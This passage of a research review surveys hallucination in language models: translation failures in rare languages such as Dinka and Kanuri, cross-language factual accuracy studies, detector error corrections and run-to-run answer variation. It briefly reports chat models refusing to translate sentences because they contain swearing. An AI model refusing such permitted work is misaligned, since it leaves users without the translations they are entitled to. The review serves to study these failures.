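Two evaluators judged 500 translations per system and found that the hallucination rate on non-medical text fell from 35% to 29% in one version and from 33% to 26% in the other. Their agreement was only moderate, but the reductions were statistically significant. BLEU on medical text hardly changed, so exposure bias seems to do more harm on unfamiliar text. It explains only some of the hallucinations, since most of them remained.

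Wang and Sennrich also measured the probability the model assigned to each word, given the words before it, in the correct translation and in a randomly chosen medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar source text, the correct translation was clearly more probable only in the first few words. After that, the words of the two sentences were about equally probable, so a translation that starts wrong loses little probability relative to the correct one in its later words. Minimum risk training increased the correct translation's advantage at later positions.

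This explains why searching more widely for the best translation can unexpectedly increase hallucination. In beam search, the software keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial translations at each step and discards the rest. Without the further training, the hallucination rate outside medicine was 27–28% when the software kept only one, 33–35% when it kept four and 37–39% when it kept 50. When the software keeps more partial translations, an unrelated sentence with an improbable opening is more likely to remain among them, and it can then become more probable than the correct translation. Beam search normally involves no random draws, so translating the sentence again would produce the same hallucination.

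Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much each prediction depends on the source text. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the score of the predicted token and works backwards through the network. At each layer it divides the score among the units that contributed to it, keeping the total constant. At the end, every token in the input has a share of the prediction, and the shares add up to 1:

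Rₜ(source text) + Rₜ(translation so far) = 1.

The first word of a translation depends entirely on the source text. In models translating English to French, the source text's share of the influence on each new word then fell as the translation grew longer. Some decline is expected, because a longer opening leaves fewer decisions about content and more grammar to keep consistent. But when the researchers replaced the opening with words from an unrelated sentence, the source text's share dropped sharply at every later position, even if the unrelated opening was a single token. Minimum risk training reduced this drop.

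Voita and colleagues also trained translation models on between one million and 30 million sentence pairs. In general, the more pairs they used, the larger the source text's share. This suggests that a model for a low-resource language would rely more on its own output, although every model in the study translated English into French. The shares also depend on the researchers' decision to count only positive contributions, which they made after finding that the alternative gave patterns that didn't look reasonable.

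### Rare languages in current systems

A general chat model usually has no separate encoder. It continues a single sequence that contains the instruction, the source text and the translation so far. Nothing in this design forces the model to translate everything in the source text.

*Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. It compared five language models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) with the mid-2026 versions of Google Translate and Microsoft Translator on translating sentences about COVID-19 between English and 36 languages. Every system did well with widely used languages. The worst results were for Dinka, Kanuri and Nigerian Fulfulde, three African languages.

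Some of the translations from these languages into English were unrelated to the source text. GPT-5.4 turned a Kanuri clause about time limits on surveillance powers into a remark about people having ten fingers and ten toes. Gemini turned a sentence about compulsory face masks in Panama into one about the Panama Papers and tax evasion, apparently based on the one word it recognised. GPT-4o translated the Fulfulde for "since you have a fever" as an instruction to prepare a mat for prayer.

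Religious content was common in these hallucinations, possibly because religious texts make up much of the written material in some small languages. A model that ignores the source text may then draw on them, much as the 2019 system drew on medical leaflets. Bansal and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The type of error also changed with the quality of the translations. In Dinka and Kanuri, output detached from the source often filled the entire medical conversation part of the test. Gemini's translations from Fulfulde were somewhat better, and its inventions were more often limited to medical terms. For example, "fever" became "frog" in several sentences. In the still better translations from Lingala and Oromo, the models tended to simplify technical terms, change the tone or get a detail wrong, with an occasional serious error. This fits the idea that the types of error depend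 on how familiar the language is, but the evidence consists of selected examples, and the researchers give no hallucination rates.

The study includes human ratings for a few languages. Four people compared Gemini's translations of 42 Dinka sentences with the correct English, and rated between 38% and 60% of them as critical errors. The same raters put the figure between 0% and 2.4% for Hindi. For Lingala it was 7.1%. Critical errors include dangerous mistranslations and output in the wrong language as well as hallucinations, so the hallucination rate for Dinka may be lower. The study also used small, inexpensive versions of Gemini and Claude, and larger ones may do better.

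Wider language coverage can make failures harder to notice, because users can see that a blank or a refusal is a failure but may not notice when a fluent sentence is about the wrong subject. Bansal and colleagues counted a language as unsupported if a model too often returned nothing, declined, repeated itself or wrote in the wrong language. By this standard, GPT-5.4 supported Dinka and GPT-4o did not. Yet GPT-5.4's translations from Dinka into English scored only 9.35 on BLEU, even after excluding the 28% of sentences that OpenAI's content filter blocked. On the Google scale that the researchers use, a score below 10 means a translation is "almost useless".

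In familiar languages, translations detached from the source text are rare. For *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) used ALMA-7B-R, a version of Llama 2 tuned for translation, to translate half a million English news sentences into each of five languages. An automatic detector flagged 0.01% of the German translations, 0.08% of the Icelandic and 0.46% of the Chinese. Native speakers confirmed severe errors in 87% of the flagged German translations and 97% of the flagged Chinese ones. Icelandic had a lower rate than Chinese despite being a smaller language, but the model had been tuned for all five languages. Hallucination was more likely when a sentence had unusual features, such as web addresses or phrases in capitals.

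Tang and colleagues then trained the model to prefer good translations to its own hallucinated ones. This cut the hallucination rate by 96% on average in the five languages, and by 89% in three languages that the extra training had not covered. These reductions are far larger than those of 2019 and 2020, but the starting rates were already tiny. The method also requires good translations to train on, which are harder to obtain for a language like Dinka.

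*Multi-Hypothesis Distillation*, a 2025 study of low-resource translation, hints that training on poor translations can increase hallucinations. The study trained small translation models on the output of a larger one. In most language pairs, training on several alternative translations of each sentence instead of one reduced hallucinations. But from English into Bambara, a West African language that the larger model handled particularly badly, training on alternatives found by beam search increased hallucinations.

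Some languages fall between these extremes because they are rare themselves but closely related to a well-covered one. *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025) tested five chat models on translation between Bangla and Sylheti, a related variety with much less written text. Human judges found hallucinated or inconsistent content in about 15–17% of the translations under ordinary prompts, and in about 13–14% when the prompt included guidance on the dialect. The definition of such content is broad and includes errors much milder than a switch of subject.

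*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) covered more than 100 translation directions. In dedicated multilingual translators of up to 12 billion parameters, hallucination rates were well above 10% in some directions, mainly those involving low-resource languages or translation out of English. The researchers traced toxic content in some of these hallucinations to the training data. Smaller models with a weaker decoder sometimes hallucinated less, which the researchers attribute partly to greater reliance on the encoder. This fits the explanation that a strong decoder can generate text with too little input from the source. Switching to another model with the same design and training data seldom removed a hallucination, but switching to a different kind of system often did.

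These studies used different languages, definitions and detection methods, so their figures can't show how fast hallucination in translation has declined. But they do show that translations detached from the source text are uncommon in the familiar languages tested and persist in some rare ones.

### Replies, refusals and small insertions

Guerreiro and colleagues also tested the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. Its failures were different, mostly output in the wrong language, extra text and failed attempts to translate. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, describe similar failures from their work at Language Weaver, a commercial translation provider. Chat models sometimes refuse to translate a sentence because it contains swearing, or add an introduction such as "Certainly!". One model, asked to translate only "1/3" into Japanese, replied that the fraction needed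 no translation and then gave one.

In failures like these, the model may have understood the source text but failed to carry out the task. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) gives examples from the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which replied to the source text as if it were a message, expanded on its topic or continued it. Strengthening a single internal feature made the model translate instead. The examples go from English into Chinese, Russian, Japanese and Arabic, so a model can fail in this way even when no rare language is involved.

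Additions of a few words are the hardest failures to detect. In one of Vasileva and Sim's examples, an English sentence mentions "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" without naming a country, and the Dutch translation names North Korea. The guess may well be right, but it isn't in the source text. Automatic measures of similarity between the source and the translation often miss such additions because the rest of the sentence is correct. Translators found additions in 22 of the 197 English–Italian translations they annotated, but this sample is too small and narrow to give a general rate.

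Unfamiliar language could make these additions more common, and Sinhala, the most widely spoken language of Sri Lanka, is a possible example. Everyday Sinhala often omits the subject of a sentence, but formal training text seldom does, and English requires one. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, point out that a translation system may therefore insert a person the source never mentions. They built a detector for Sinhala-to-English translation and ran it on eight neural systems, and it flagged about ten times as many sentences for some as for others. However, they had trained it on artificial errors, and it flags a sentence for a single suspicious word, which may be a harmless paraphrase. These results suggest that the choice of system matters a great deal, but they don't show how often any of the eight adds something that isn't in the source.

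## Hallucination rates across languages

Unlike a translation, an answer to an ordinary question has no source text to check it against, so researchers compare it with an encyclopaedia article, a reference answer or an expert's knowledge. Studies that did this in several languages came to different conclusions. The largest found no link between the amount of text that exists in a language and the share of answers that are hallucinated. Most of the smaller studies found more hallucination in low-resource languages, in some cases several times as much as in English.

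### Thirty languages and no trend

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested eleven small open models from six families, each with at most nine billion parameters, on questions about Wikipedia articles in 30 languages. GPT-4 wrote one or two questions about each of 25,685 articles, 51,133 in total, and the models answered them at length.

There were too many answers to check by hand, so the researchers trained a version of Llama 3 8B to compare each answer with the opening section of the article and mark each token as hallucinated or not. The training data consisted of about 30,000 passages containing artificial errors, machine-translated into all 30 languages.

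The detector makes mistakes too, and the researchers corrected for them. Its precision, P, is the share of flagged tokens that really are hallucinated, and its recall, R, is the share of hallucinated tokens that it flags. To measure both, they had GPT-4 write passages in each language and insert errors at known places. The estimated hallucination rate is

HR = (P × H_det) / (R × N) × 100%,

where H_det is the number of tokens the detector flagged and N is the number of tokens in the answers. Suppose it flags 1,000 of 20,000 tokens, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.5. About 600 of the flagged tokens are then real hallucinations. Since the detector finds only half of all hallucinated tokens, the answers contain about 1,200, which is 6% of the total.

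The models' average rates ranged from 7% to 12%. Of the 30 languages, Sindhi, a language of southern Pakistan with only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate (5.83%), and Hebrew had the highest (16.81%). The rate did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or the size of its Wikipedia. The models generally wrote longer answers in languages they handled well, so those answers contained more hallucinated tokens in total, but the rate per token was unrelated to length.

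Models with up to three billion parameters hallucinated more overall than those with seven to nine billion. The researchers also report that models supporting more languages hallucinated more, with a correlation of 0.88 and a p-value of 0.049. Those figures imply only five data points, since the same correlation among eleven models would have a p-value below 0.001. The model families range from Gemma, which officially supports only English, to EuroLLM, which supports 35 languages. With so few points, any other difference between these families could produce the correlation.

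### The same questions in several languages

In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked four Llama and Mistral models, of 7 to 70 billion parameters, about the same 7,400 simple facts in English, German, Hindi, Bangla and Urdu. They also used multiple-choice exam questions in all of these languages except Urdu. They counted every wrong answer as a hallucination.

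| Average over four models | Accuracy in English | Change in German | Change in Hindi | Change in Bangla | Change in Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a place | 77% | −17% | −58% | −64% | −66% |
| Country of a place | 78% | −35% | −56% | −64% | −65% |
| Official language | 81% | −9% | −49% | −62% | −53% |
| Science exams | 61% | −11% | −31% | −31% | – |
| Humanities exams | 66% | −15% | −30% | −36% | – |

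The changes are relative to English, so a 66% fall from 77% leaves an accuracy of about 26%. When asked in English for the capital of Irion County, Texas, Llama 70B correctly answered Mertzon, but it answered Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bangla.

Some of this gap comes from the scoring. An answer counted as correct only if it contained the reference answer letter for letter, and a name can have several spellings in Hindi or Urdu. This rule agreed with human judgement on over 95% of the English answers checked and over 88% of the others. About a tenth of the translated questions and answers also contained errors, mostly in spelling. Llama 70B scored 86% on capitals in English and about 31% in Urdu. Even if every one of these problems had turned a right answer into a wrong one, correcting them would raise the Urdu score by only about 20 points, so they don't explain most of the gap.

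Accuracy fell less on the exams, where the model picks one of four letters and a random guess is right a quarter of the time. To name a place in Bangla, a model must also write the name in Bangla script, and the models often replied in English until the researchers told them not to. Some of the extra errors may therefore come from difficulty writing the answer rather than finding it.

Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CCL-XCoT*, translated 500 English questions about Singaporean culture into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Language experts judged the answers. Llama 3.1 70B's answers were free of hallucination 85% of the time in English, 50% in Malay, 42% in Chinese and 24% in Tamil.

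These experts required an answer to be complete as well as accurate, so one that correctly explained Singapore's "kampong spirit", the mutual support of traditional village life, failed if it left out where the spirit came from. An incomplete answer isn't a hallucination in the usual sense, so the 76% failure rate in Tamil overstates how much the model invented. The failure rates also don't follow the amount of text in each language, since the model did better in Malay than in Chinese, which has far more text. Many terms in Singaporean culture, such as *kampong*, are Malay words, which may have helped.

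Much of the knowledge missing from the Tamil answers was available in English. After fine-tuning on English examples about Singapore, Gemma 7B gave hallucination-free answers to only 1% of the Tamil questions. When Zheng and colleagues instead trained it to reason and answer in English before replying in Tamil, the figure rose to 38%. Further training the model to form similar representations of equivalent text in different languages raised it to 60%.

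A model can also hallucinate when its prompt contains the answer. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, gave five models a Wikipedia passage and a question whose answer appears word for word in the passage. A detector then marked the tokens that the passage didn't support. The test, MultiWikiQHalluA, used 1,000 questions in each of four languages.

| Hallucination rate (%) | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
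|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, per answer | 7 | 17 | 52 | 60 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, per token | 3 | 9 | 17 | 36 |
| Qwen3 14B, per answer | 2 | 4 | 12 | 26 |
| Qwen3 14B, per token | 1 | 3 | 8 | 17 |
| Cogito Llama 70B, per answer | 3 | 6 | 8 | 19 |
| Cogito Llama 70B, per token | 2 | 5 | 7 | 15 |

Icelandic had the highest rate in all five models by both measures. The models didn't need to recall any facts for this task, so gaps in their knowledge can't be the main explanation. Unless the detector was inaccurate, they either understood the Icelandic less well or had more trouble writing the answer.

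### Weaker evidence for a gap

In *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) had Llama, Qwen and Aya models write biographies in 19 languages and checked them against Wikipedia. They found that hallucination rates varied, especially between high- and low-resource languages. The method requires a Wikipedia page and can't confirm true details that a short page omits.

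The evidence from conversation is much harder to interpret. In *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages* (2025), Das, Hasan and colleagues translated English dialogues into Hindi, Farsi and Mandarin and had six models reply. They conclude that the models hallucinated very little in Mandarin and significantly more in Hindi and Farsi. But their automatic scores conflict. On one set of dialogues, GPT-4o's Hindi replies scored 99.9 on a measure of factual consistency but 8.1 on whether the reply follows logically, and GPT-3.5 scored better on the second measure in Hindi than in Mandarin, contrary to the overall conclusion.

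Das and colleagues also counted irrelevant replies as hallucinations. For example, GPT-3.5 was asked in Hindi how old its children were and replied that it would be happy to help answer the question. The reply is poor but contains nothing false. The study also has no English results for comparison.

*So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?* (Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma, 2026) reports hallucination rates of 5–19% on 99 Burmese questions about mpox, depending on the model and prompt. On 50 general questions in Armenian, the rates were 32% for Llama 3.1 70B, 42% for Gemini 2.5 and 56% for HyGPT 10B, an Armenian model. There are no results for the same questions in English, so we can't tell from these figures how much the language contributed.

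The hallucination rates are unreliable. A program compared each answer with the reference answer and counted contradictions as hallucinations. One model gave the reference answer, Tallinn, when asked where the 1980 Summer Olympics took place, but the program still labelled it a contradiction. (The Games were in Moscow, with the sailing in Tallinn.) In a version of the Armenian test that supplied a passage, human checkers judged 17 of Gemini's answers correct that the program had labelled contradictions. Gemini's reported rate of 30% implies only 15 contradictions in total, so the published figures are inconsistent.

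### Tokens, answers and length

The studies use different units, and the choice of unit can reverse a ranking. The figures below are invented.

| In 100 answers | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 30,000 | 12,000 |
| Hallucinated tokens | 2,400 | 1,800 |
| Rate per token | 8% | 15% |
| Answers with any hallucination | 80 | 45 |

Answers in language B contain fewer hallucinated tokens than answers in language A, and fewer of them contain any hallucination, but the rate per token is nearly twice as high in B. This is because answers in B are short, so a hallucination takes up a third of an answer instead of a tenth. A user is more likely to get a fully correct answer in B, although a sentence picked at random from the answers is more likely to be correct in A.

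The choice of unit also makes a large difference in real data. In Thoresen and Smart's test of Qwen3 0.6B, the Danish rate was three times the German rate per answer, but less than twice the German rate per token. However, the choice of unit doesn't explain the conflict between the two studies, because Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found no trend in rates per token, while Thoresen and Smart found higher rates in Icelandic with either unit.

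Thoresen and Smart suspect that token splitting raises the hallucination rate per token in low-resource languages, where the same content takes more tokens. This would happen only if the token count grew by a larger factor for the wrong words than for the rest. In a ten-word sentence with one wrong name, if the name takes two tokens and every other word takes one, the rate is 2 in 11, or 18%. If every word takes three times as many tokens, the rate is still 18%. But if the other nine words take three tokens each and the name takes ten, the rate rises to 10 in 37, or 27%. Models often get names wrong, and a foreign name written in another script may well split into more tokens than the words around it.

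Splitting text into more tokens can raise the rate per answer more directly, because each extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of correct tokens, independently of each other, it would flag at least one token in about 10% of correct ten-token answers and 26% of correct thirty-token answers.

A model can also have a low hallucination rate because its answers are vague. SeaLLM 1.5B, a small model for South-East Asian languages, had one of the lowest rates on the Burmese questions, about 5% with the simplest prompt, but Trivedi and colleagues found that 40–50% of its responses were very generic. In one of their examples, a model asked for the symptoms of mpox answered that there were many, mainly fever and skin problems, and advised the reader to be careful. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues measured whether answers were correct but not how much of the question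 they covered, so vague answers could also explain a low rate in their study. They checked 60 answers by hand, all from one model in German and Arabic, and found most of them fluent and relevant, but nobody checked Sindhi answers this way.

### Local and translated questions

Differences in the questions are a more likely explanation for the conflict. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues drew each language's questions from its own Wikipedia, so the models answered different questions in Sindhi and Hebrew. They also used only articles of at least 2,000 characters with a history of collaborative editing. In a small Wikipedia, the articles that meet these criteria may be mostly about famous subjects, which the models' English training data covers well. In a larger one, more of the articles may be about minor local subjects. The questions in less familiar languages would then be easier, which would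 hide the effect of the unfamiliarity. Nobody has tested this, but a researcher could do so by translating the Sindhi and Hebrew questions into English and giving them to the same models.

Datta and colleagues asked the same questions in every language, and accuracy on the simple facts fell by half or more in Hindi and Urdu. Both languages are also among the 30 in the larger study, so the two results are not about different languages. One obvious difference between the studies is their choice of questions.

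Translated questions have their own bias, however, because English is usually the original language of the facts. A model has had far more chances to learn the capital of a Texan county from English text than from Urdu text. A question about a Pakistani village might show a smaller gap, or a reversed one. The fall of half to two thirds is therefore a better guide to how models answer an Urdu speaker's questions about the English-speaking world than to how they answer questions about local matters.

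The finding of no trend applies only to languages that GPT-4 could write reasonably well in early 2025. The researchers originally wanted to include languages such as Amharic, Hausa and Tamil but left them out because even GPT-4 and Gemini wrote them too badly to produce test data. One of these, Tamil, had the worst results in the Singapore test.

Larger models usually lose less accuracy in an unfamiliar language. On questions asking which country a place is in, Mistral 7B's accuracy was 93% lower in Bangla than in English, while Llama 70B's was 46% lower. The result from Obaid ul Islam and colleagues is harder to explain because they tested only small models, which should have made a gap between languages easier to find.

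### Errors in the detectors

Most of the nearly threefold difference between the hallucination rates for Hebrew and Sindhi comes from the correction for detector errors. In Hebrew, the detector had a precision of 83% but a recall of only 33%, so the correction multiplies the share of flagged tokens by about 2.5. In Sindhi, with a precision of 82% and a recall of 69%, it multiplies that share by about 1.2. Working backwards from the published rates, the detector flagged about 6.7% of Hebrew tokens and 4.9% of Sindhi ones.

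Without this kind of correction, a detector that misses two thirds of hallucinations would make the rate in Hebrew look much lower than it is. But the correction is accurate only if the detector performs as well on real answers as on the test passages, and its precision depends on how common hallucinations are. Suppose a detector catches 70% of hallucinated tokens and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. If half the tokens in the test passages are hallucinated, its precision is 93%. If 8% are hallucinated in real answers, it flags 10.2% of tokens, and only a little more than half of those are hallucinated. The formula, still using 93%, gives a rate of 13.6% instead of 8%.

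GPT-4 inserted between four and five errors, on average, into each short test passage, so the published hallucination rates may well be too high. The size of the overestimate would vary between languages if the rate of false alarms did.

For Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, the researchers also paid people to mark the errors. Rates calculated from the human labels correlated well (0.83) with those from GPT-4's labels, but using the human labels lowered the German rates by about a quarter and raised the Arabic ones by about a tenth. All five languages have plenty of text, and the human judges worked on the same error-filled passages, so the check doesn't show how accurate the rates are for Sindhi or Urdu.

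Random errors of this size also weaken correlations, so noisy estimates for 30 languages could hide a real increase in hallucination as text becomes scarcer. The absence of a correlation is therefore weak evidence that there is no effect.

Other detectors also perform unevenly across languages. The detector in *MultiHaluDet* (2026), which uses a model's internal numbers, did almost as well in French as in English, noticeably worse in Bangla and worst in Amharic. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) tested how well models find hallucinations in English, Arabic, Turkish and Hindi text. The models did best in English and worst in Hindi, and in all four languages they were best at spotting wrong names and worst at spotting hallucinated sentences. If models invent whole sentences more often in unfamiliar languages, detectors will miss more hallucinations in those languages and understate the rate.

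Thoresen and Smart did not correct for detector errors, and they warn that false alarms may be more common in low-resource languages. But the detector flagged 15% of Cogito Llama 70B's Icelandic tokens, so its false-alarm rate on that model's answers can't be much above 15%. If the rate was similar for Qwen3 0.6B, which had 36% of its Icelandic tokens flagged, at least 20% of those tokens were real hallucinations, compared with at most 3% in English. The gap between the two languages is therefore probably real for the smallest model, but false alarms could in principle account for all of it for the largest.

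### Changes in the type of hallucination

Datta and colleagues count every wrong answer as a hallucination, so a higher hallucination rate in their study means only lower accuracy. Determining whether the types of error also differ between languages would require sorting the wrong answers by type.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues tried to do this. They distinguished six types:

- a wrong name or number, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin"
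- a wrong relation, as in "Barack Obama is the wife of Michelle Obama"
- a statement that contradicts the evidence
- an invented thing or event
- a subjective opinion
- a claim that nobody can check against the article

The types of error are hard to tell apart. For example, the sentence about the Eiffel Tower also contradicts the evidence. People agreed less about the type of an error than about whether there was one, and the detector was also less accurate at naming types. On the passages with human labels, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 59% and 73% for finding hallucinated tokens, but only between 30% and 52% when it also had to name the type. The researchers judged this too unreliable and published no rates by type. The human labels can't provide those rates either, because they describe errors that GPT-4 was instructed to insert.

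Zheng and colleagues offer the clearest evidence that the type of error changes with the language. Their models, fine-tuned on English examples, made different mistakes on the same questions in different languages. In Chinese and Malay, they typically added unnecessary claims or misread terms such as *cendol*, a dessert. In Tamil, over 90% of the hallucinations were unrelated to the question. The comparison covers only errors, so the lower accuracy in Tamil doesn't by itself explain the difference.

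The errors also changed as the models improved. With the full method, the remaining mistakes in Chinese and Malay were mostly details such as a wrong year or road name, while those in Tamil became rarer and more varied. This resembles translation, where Bansal and colleagues found output unrelated to the source text in the languages that were handled worst and mostly smaller errors in those handled better.

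The evidence is still limited. Zheng and colleagues give no counts by type for Chinese and Malay, and the models were small and had just been fine-tuned on English instructions. The Tamil questions looked nothing like those examples, so that training may partly explain the unrelated answers. A model with better training in Tamil might stay on the subject and still get the facts wrong. The "unrelated" category may also include answers about similar subjects. One example answers the question about kampong spirit by describing *kiasu*, the fear of missing out, which is also an idea from Singaporean culture.

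The Burmese answers included both clear but false statements and incoherent ones. One response falsely said that children can't catch mpox. Another said that the people most at risk were "diseases, symptoms, and other disease contacts", which Trivedi and colleagues call semantic collapse. The second error hardly counts as a hallucination, because no reader would believe it. If such failures become more common as a language becomes less familiar, a study that counts them as hallucinations will find a steeper rise than one that counts only plausible falsehoods. Das and colleagues describe the errors in Mandarin as mostly minor and those in Hindi and Farsi as more pronounced, but in one of their Mandarin examples the model responds to an emotional remark with a lecture on Newtonian mechanics.

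### Newer models

The newest commercial model in these question-answering studies is Gemini 2.5, from 2025, and it was tested only on the small Burmese and Armenian sets. Developers have begun to publish their own multilingual tests. Anthropic's system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 includes the accuracy gap between English and several low-resource languages. This gap doesn't give a hallucination rate, because it may include questions the model declined to answer.

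Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from 2026, for factual hallucination in 12 languages using Google's ECLeKTic dataset, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the model's system card. The questions come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them, so researchers can separate the original language from the query language. A model that answers correctly in the original language but not in another has learnt the fact but failed to use it, while a model that fails in both may never have learnt it.

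## Answers that change from run to run

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in Hindi but incorrectly in Hebrew. A single answer can't show whether the model would make the same mistake on every run, so an experimenter has to ask the identical question many times.

### Why identical prompts give different answers

Most of the variation comes from sampling tokens at random. Setting the temperature to zero should remove this randomness, but some variation can remain.

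Rounding is one reason answers change from run to run. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can slightly change the result of a long sum. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) as 0.6. A server that processes many users' requests together may add the same numbers in a different order each time. This matters only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but a long answer contains many tokens, and one different token can change everything that follows.

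Many recent models are also mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) studied two such models in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*. In both, the router picks eight of 128 experts in each layer. If the eighth and ninth choices are nearly tied, a rounding difference can swap them and send the token through a different expert.

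It's hard to say how much each cause contributes. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, varied more between runs than the other models tested. On 181 difficult questions, it scored 18.8% in one run and 26.5% in another. The paper links this variation to the model's experts, but the model was sampling at a temperature of 0.7, which would make any model's answers vary.

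### Stable scores and unstable answers

Comparing a model's scores across repeated runs of a test reveals little about how often its individual answers change. If a model has a 70% chance of being right on each of 1,000 questions, its score will typically move by only 1.4 percentage points between runs, but it will get about 420 of the questions right in only one of any two runs. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper by the developers of an Arabic-centred model, ran each test three times and found that almost 90% of the scores varied by less than one point. The scores varied most on a test of only 100 questions, as expected from chance alone.

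Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, put each multiple-choice question to a model ten times and called the model consistent on that question if it chose the same option at least nine times. At low temperatures, small models with two to eight billion parameters typically gave consistent answers to 50–80% of the questions. Models with almost the same accuracy could differ greatly in consistency.

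The table shows some of their results. The general test is MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, and the medical test is MedQA, which comes from the US medical licensing exam.

| Model and test | Temperature | Average accuracy | Answered consistently | Consistently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, general | 0.3 | 64.5% | 79% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, general | 1.0 | 61.6% | 50% | 7% |
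| Llama 3.3 70B, general | 0.3 | 80.5% | 98% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general | 1.0 | 80.5% | 94% | 16% |
| Granite 3.1 8B Instruct, general | 0.3 | 64.0% | 78% | 21% |
| Granite 3.1 8B Instruct, medical | 0.3 | 43.3% | 75% | 44% |

The larger Llama model answers more consistently, including when it is wrong. On English exam questions that it answers with a single letter, it gets about 19.5% wrong in any one run, and on 18% of the questions it gives the same wrong answer nearly every time. Almost all of its errors on these questions therefore repeat from run to run.

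The two Granite rows compare a familiar subject with a less familiar one, medicine, which lies outside the areas where IBM's Granite models are strongest. The model's accuracy was about 21 points lower in medicine, but its answers were almost as consistent. Consistently wrong answers rose from roughly 58% of its errors to 78%, whereas this share should have fallen if unfamiliarity mainly made answers noisier. The comparison is not a clean test of unfamiliarity, because the medical questions have five options instead of four and may simply be harder. Still, it suggests that a model is not always inconsistent in subjects where it is less accurate.

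By contrast, Bandarkar and colleagues report significantly more variation between runs in lower-resource languages. They tested two open models from 2025, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and mention the finding in passing in a study of which experts within a model hold which facts.

In the study's main data, each model answered 383 questions in 12 languages, and GLM-4.5-Air got 202 of them right in some languages and wrong in others. Random variation alone can produce this pattern, so it doesn't establish that the model knew these facts only in certain languages. If a model had a 70% chance of answering a question correctly in each of the 12 languages, it would get the question right in all 12 only 1.4% of the time (0.7¹²), and nearly every such question would look inconsistent between languages.

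A model's answers aren't always less consistent in a rarer language. In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025), gpt-oss-20b was markedly inconsistent over five runs in Romanian, but DeepSeek's models were inconsistent in English as well as in Romanian and Hungarian. Other models, including Llama 4 Scout, gave consistent answers.

### A flattened or a shifted distribution

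In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues at Google (2025) asked whether the gap in accuracy between languages comes from random variation in a model's answers or from consistent mistakes. One of their examples is the question "When was Kreeda Bharti established?", about an Indian organisation with a Wikipedia article only in Hindi. Gemini 2.5 Flash confidently gives the correct year, 1992, in Hindi, but often gets the question wrong in Hebrew.

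If the model couldn't connect the Hebrew question with the fact at all, it would guess from a wide range of dates not centred on 1992. If the connection were weak, its answers would scatter around 1992. Piratla and colleagues describe these as two kinds of change in the model's distribution of answers.

They assume that a model gives each possible answer i a score zᵢ and that its probability in the original language is proportional to exp(αₛzᵢ), where αₛ is a scale. A larger scale concentrates the probability on the best-scoring answer. In the query language, one of two things happens:

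- The distribution flattens. The scores keep their pattern but the scale shrinks to αₜ, so the answers vary more and the most frequent one stays the same.
- The distribution shifts. The scores themselves change, and a different answer becomes the most frequent.

The relative scale is γ = αₜ/αₛ. Flattening changes the probabilities exactly as a temperature of 1/γ would, so a relative scale of 0.5 has the same effect as doubling the temperature. The following invented figures show both changes for a question with three possible answers.

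| Probability of each answer | 1992 | 1986 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original language | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Query language, flattened (γ = 0.5) | 59% | 26% | 15% |
| Query language, shifted | 26% | 59% | 15% |

With one answer in each language, the two answers match 52% of the time in the flattened case and 30% of the time in the shifted case, so a single comparison barely distinguishes the two cases. Without any randomness, the answers would always match in the flattened case and never in the shifted one. Piratla and colleagues prove that, in general, as variance falls, agreement between the languages rises if the distribution has only flattened and approaches zero if it has shifted. An experimenter can therefore tell the two cases apart by reducing the variance and measuring how agreement changes.

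### What a majority vote can repair

The simplest way to reduce the variance is to ask several times and keep the most frequent answer. Take the earlier example of a model that gets 70 of 100 dialect questions right. If each question has a 0.7 probability of success in each run, the chance that at least six of 11 runs are right is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to 11,

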